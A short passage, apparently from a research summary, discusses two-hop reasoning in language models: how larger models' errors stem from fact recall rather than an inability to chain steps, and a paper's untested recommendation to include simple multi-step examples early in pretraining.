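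Larger models do learn to take two steps. On two-hop questions, the large open-weight models that Detkov and colleagues tested made errors only when they had to recall the facts. Duplicate storage and mismatched formats are most worth testing in models like these, because an inability to take two steps doesn't explain their errors. The paper recommends including simple multi-step examples early in pretraining. The 64 runs did not test this recommendation, but it agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the share of two-hop examples determined how soon their small models generalized.
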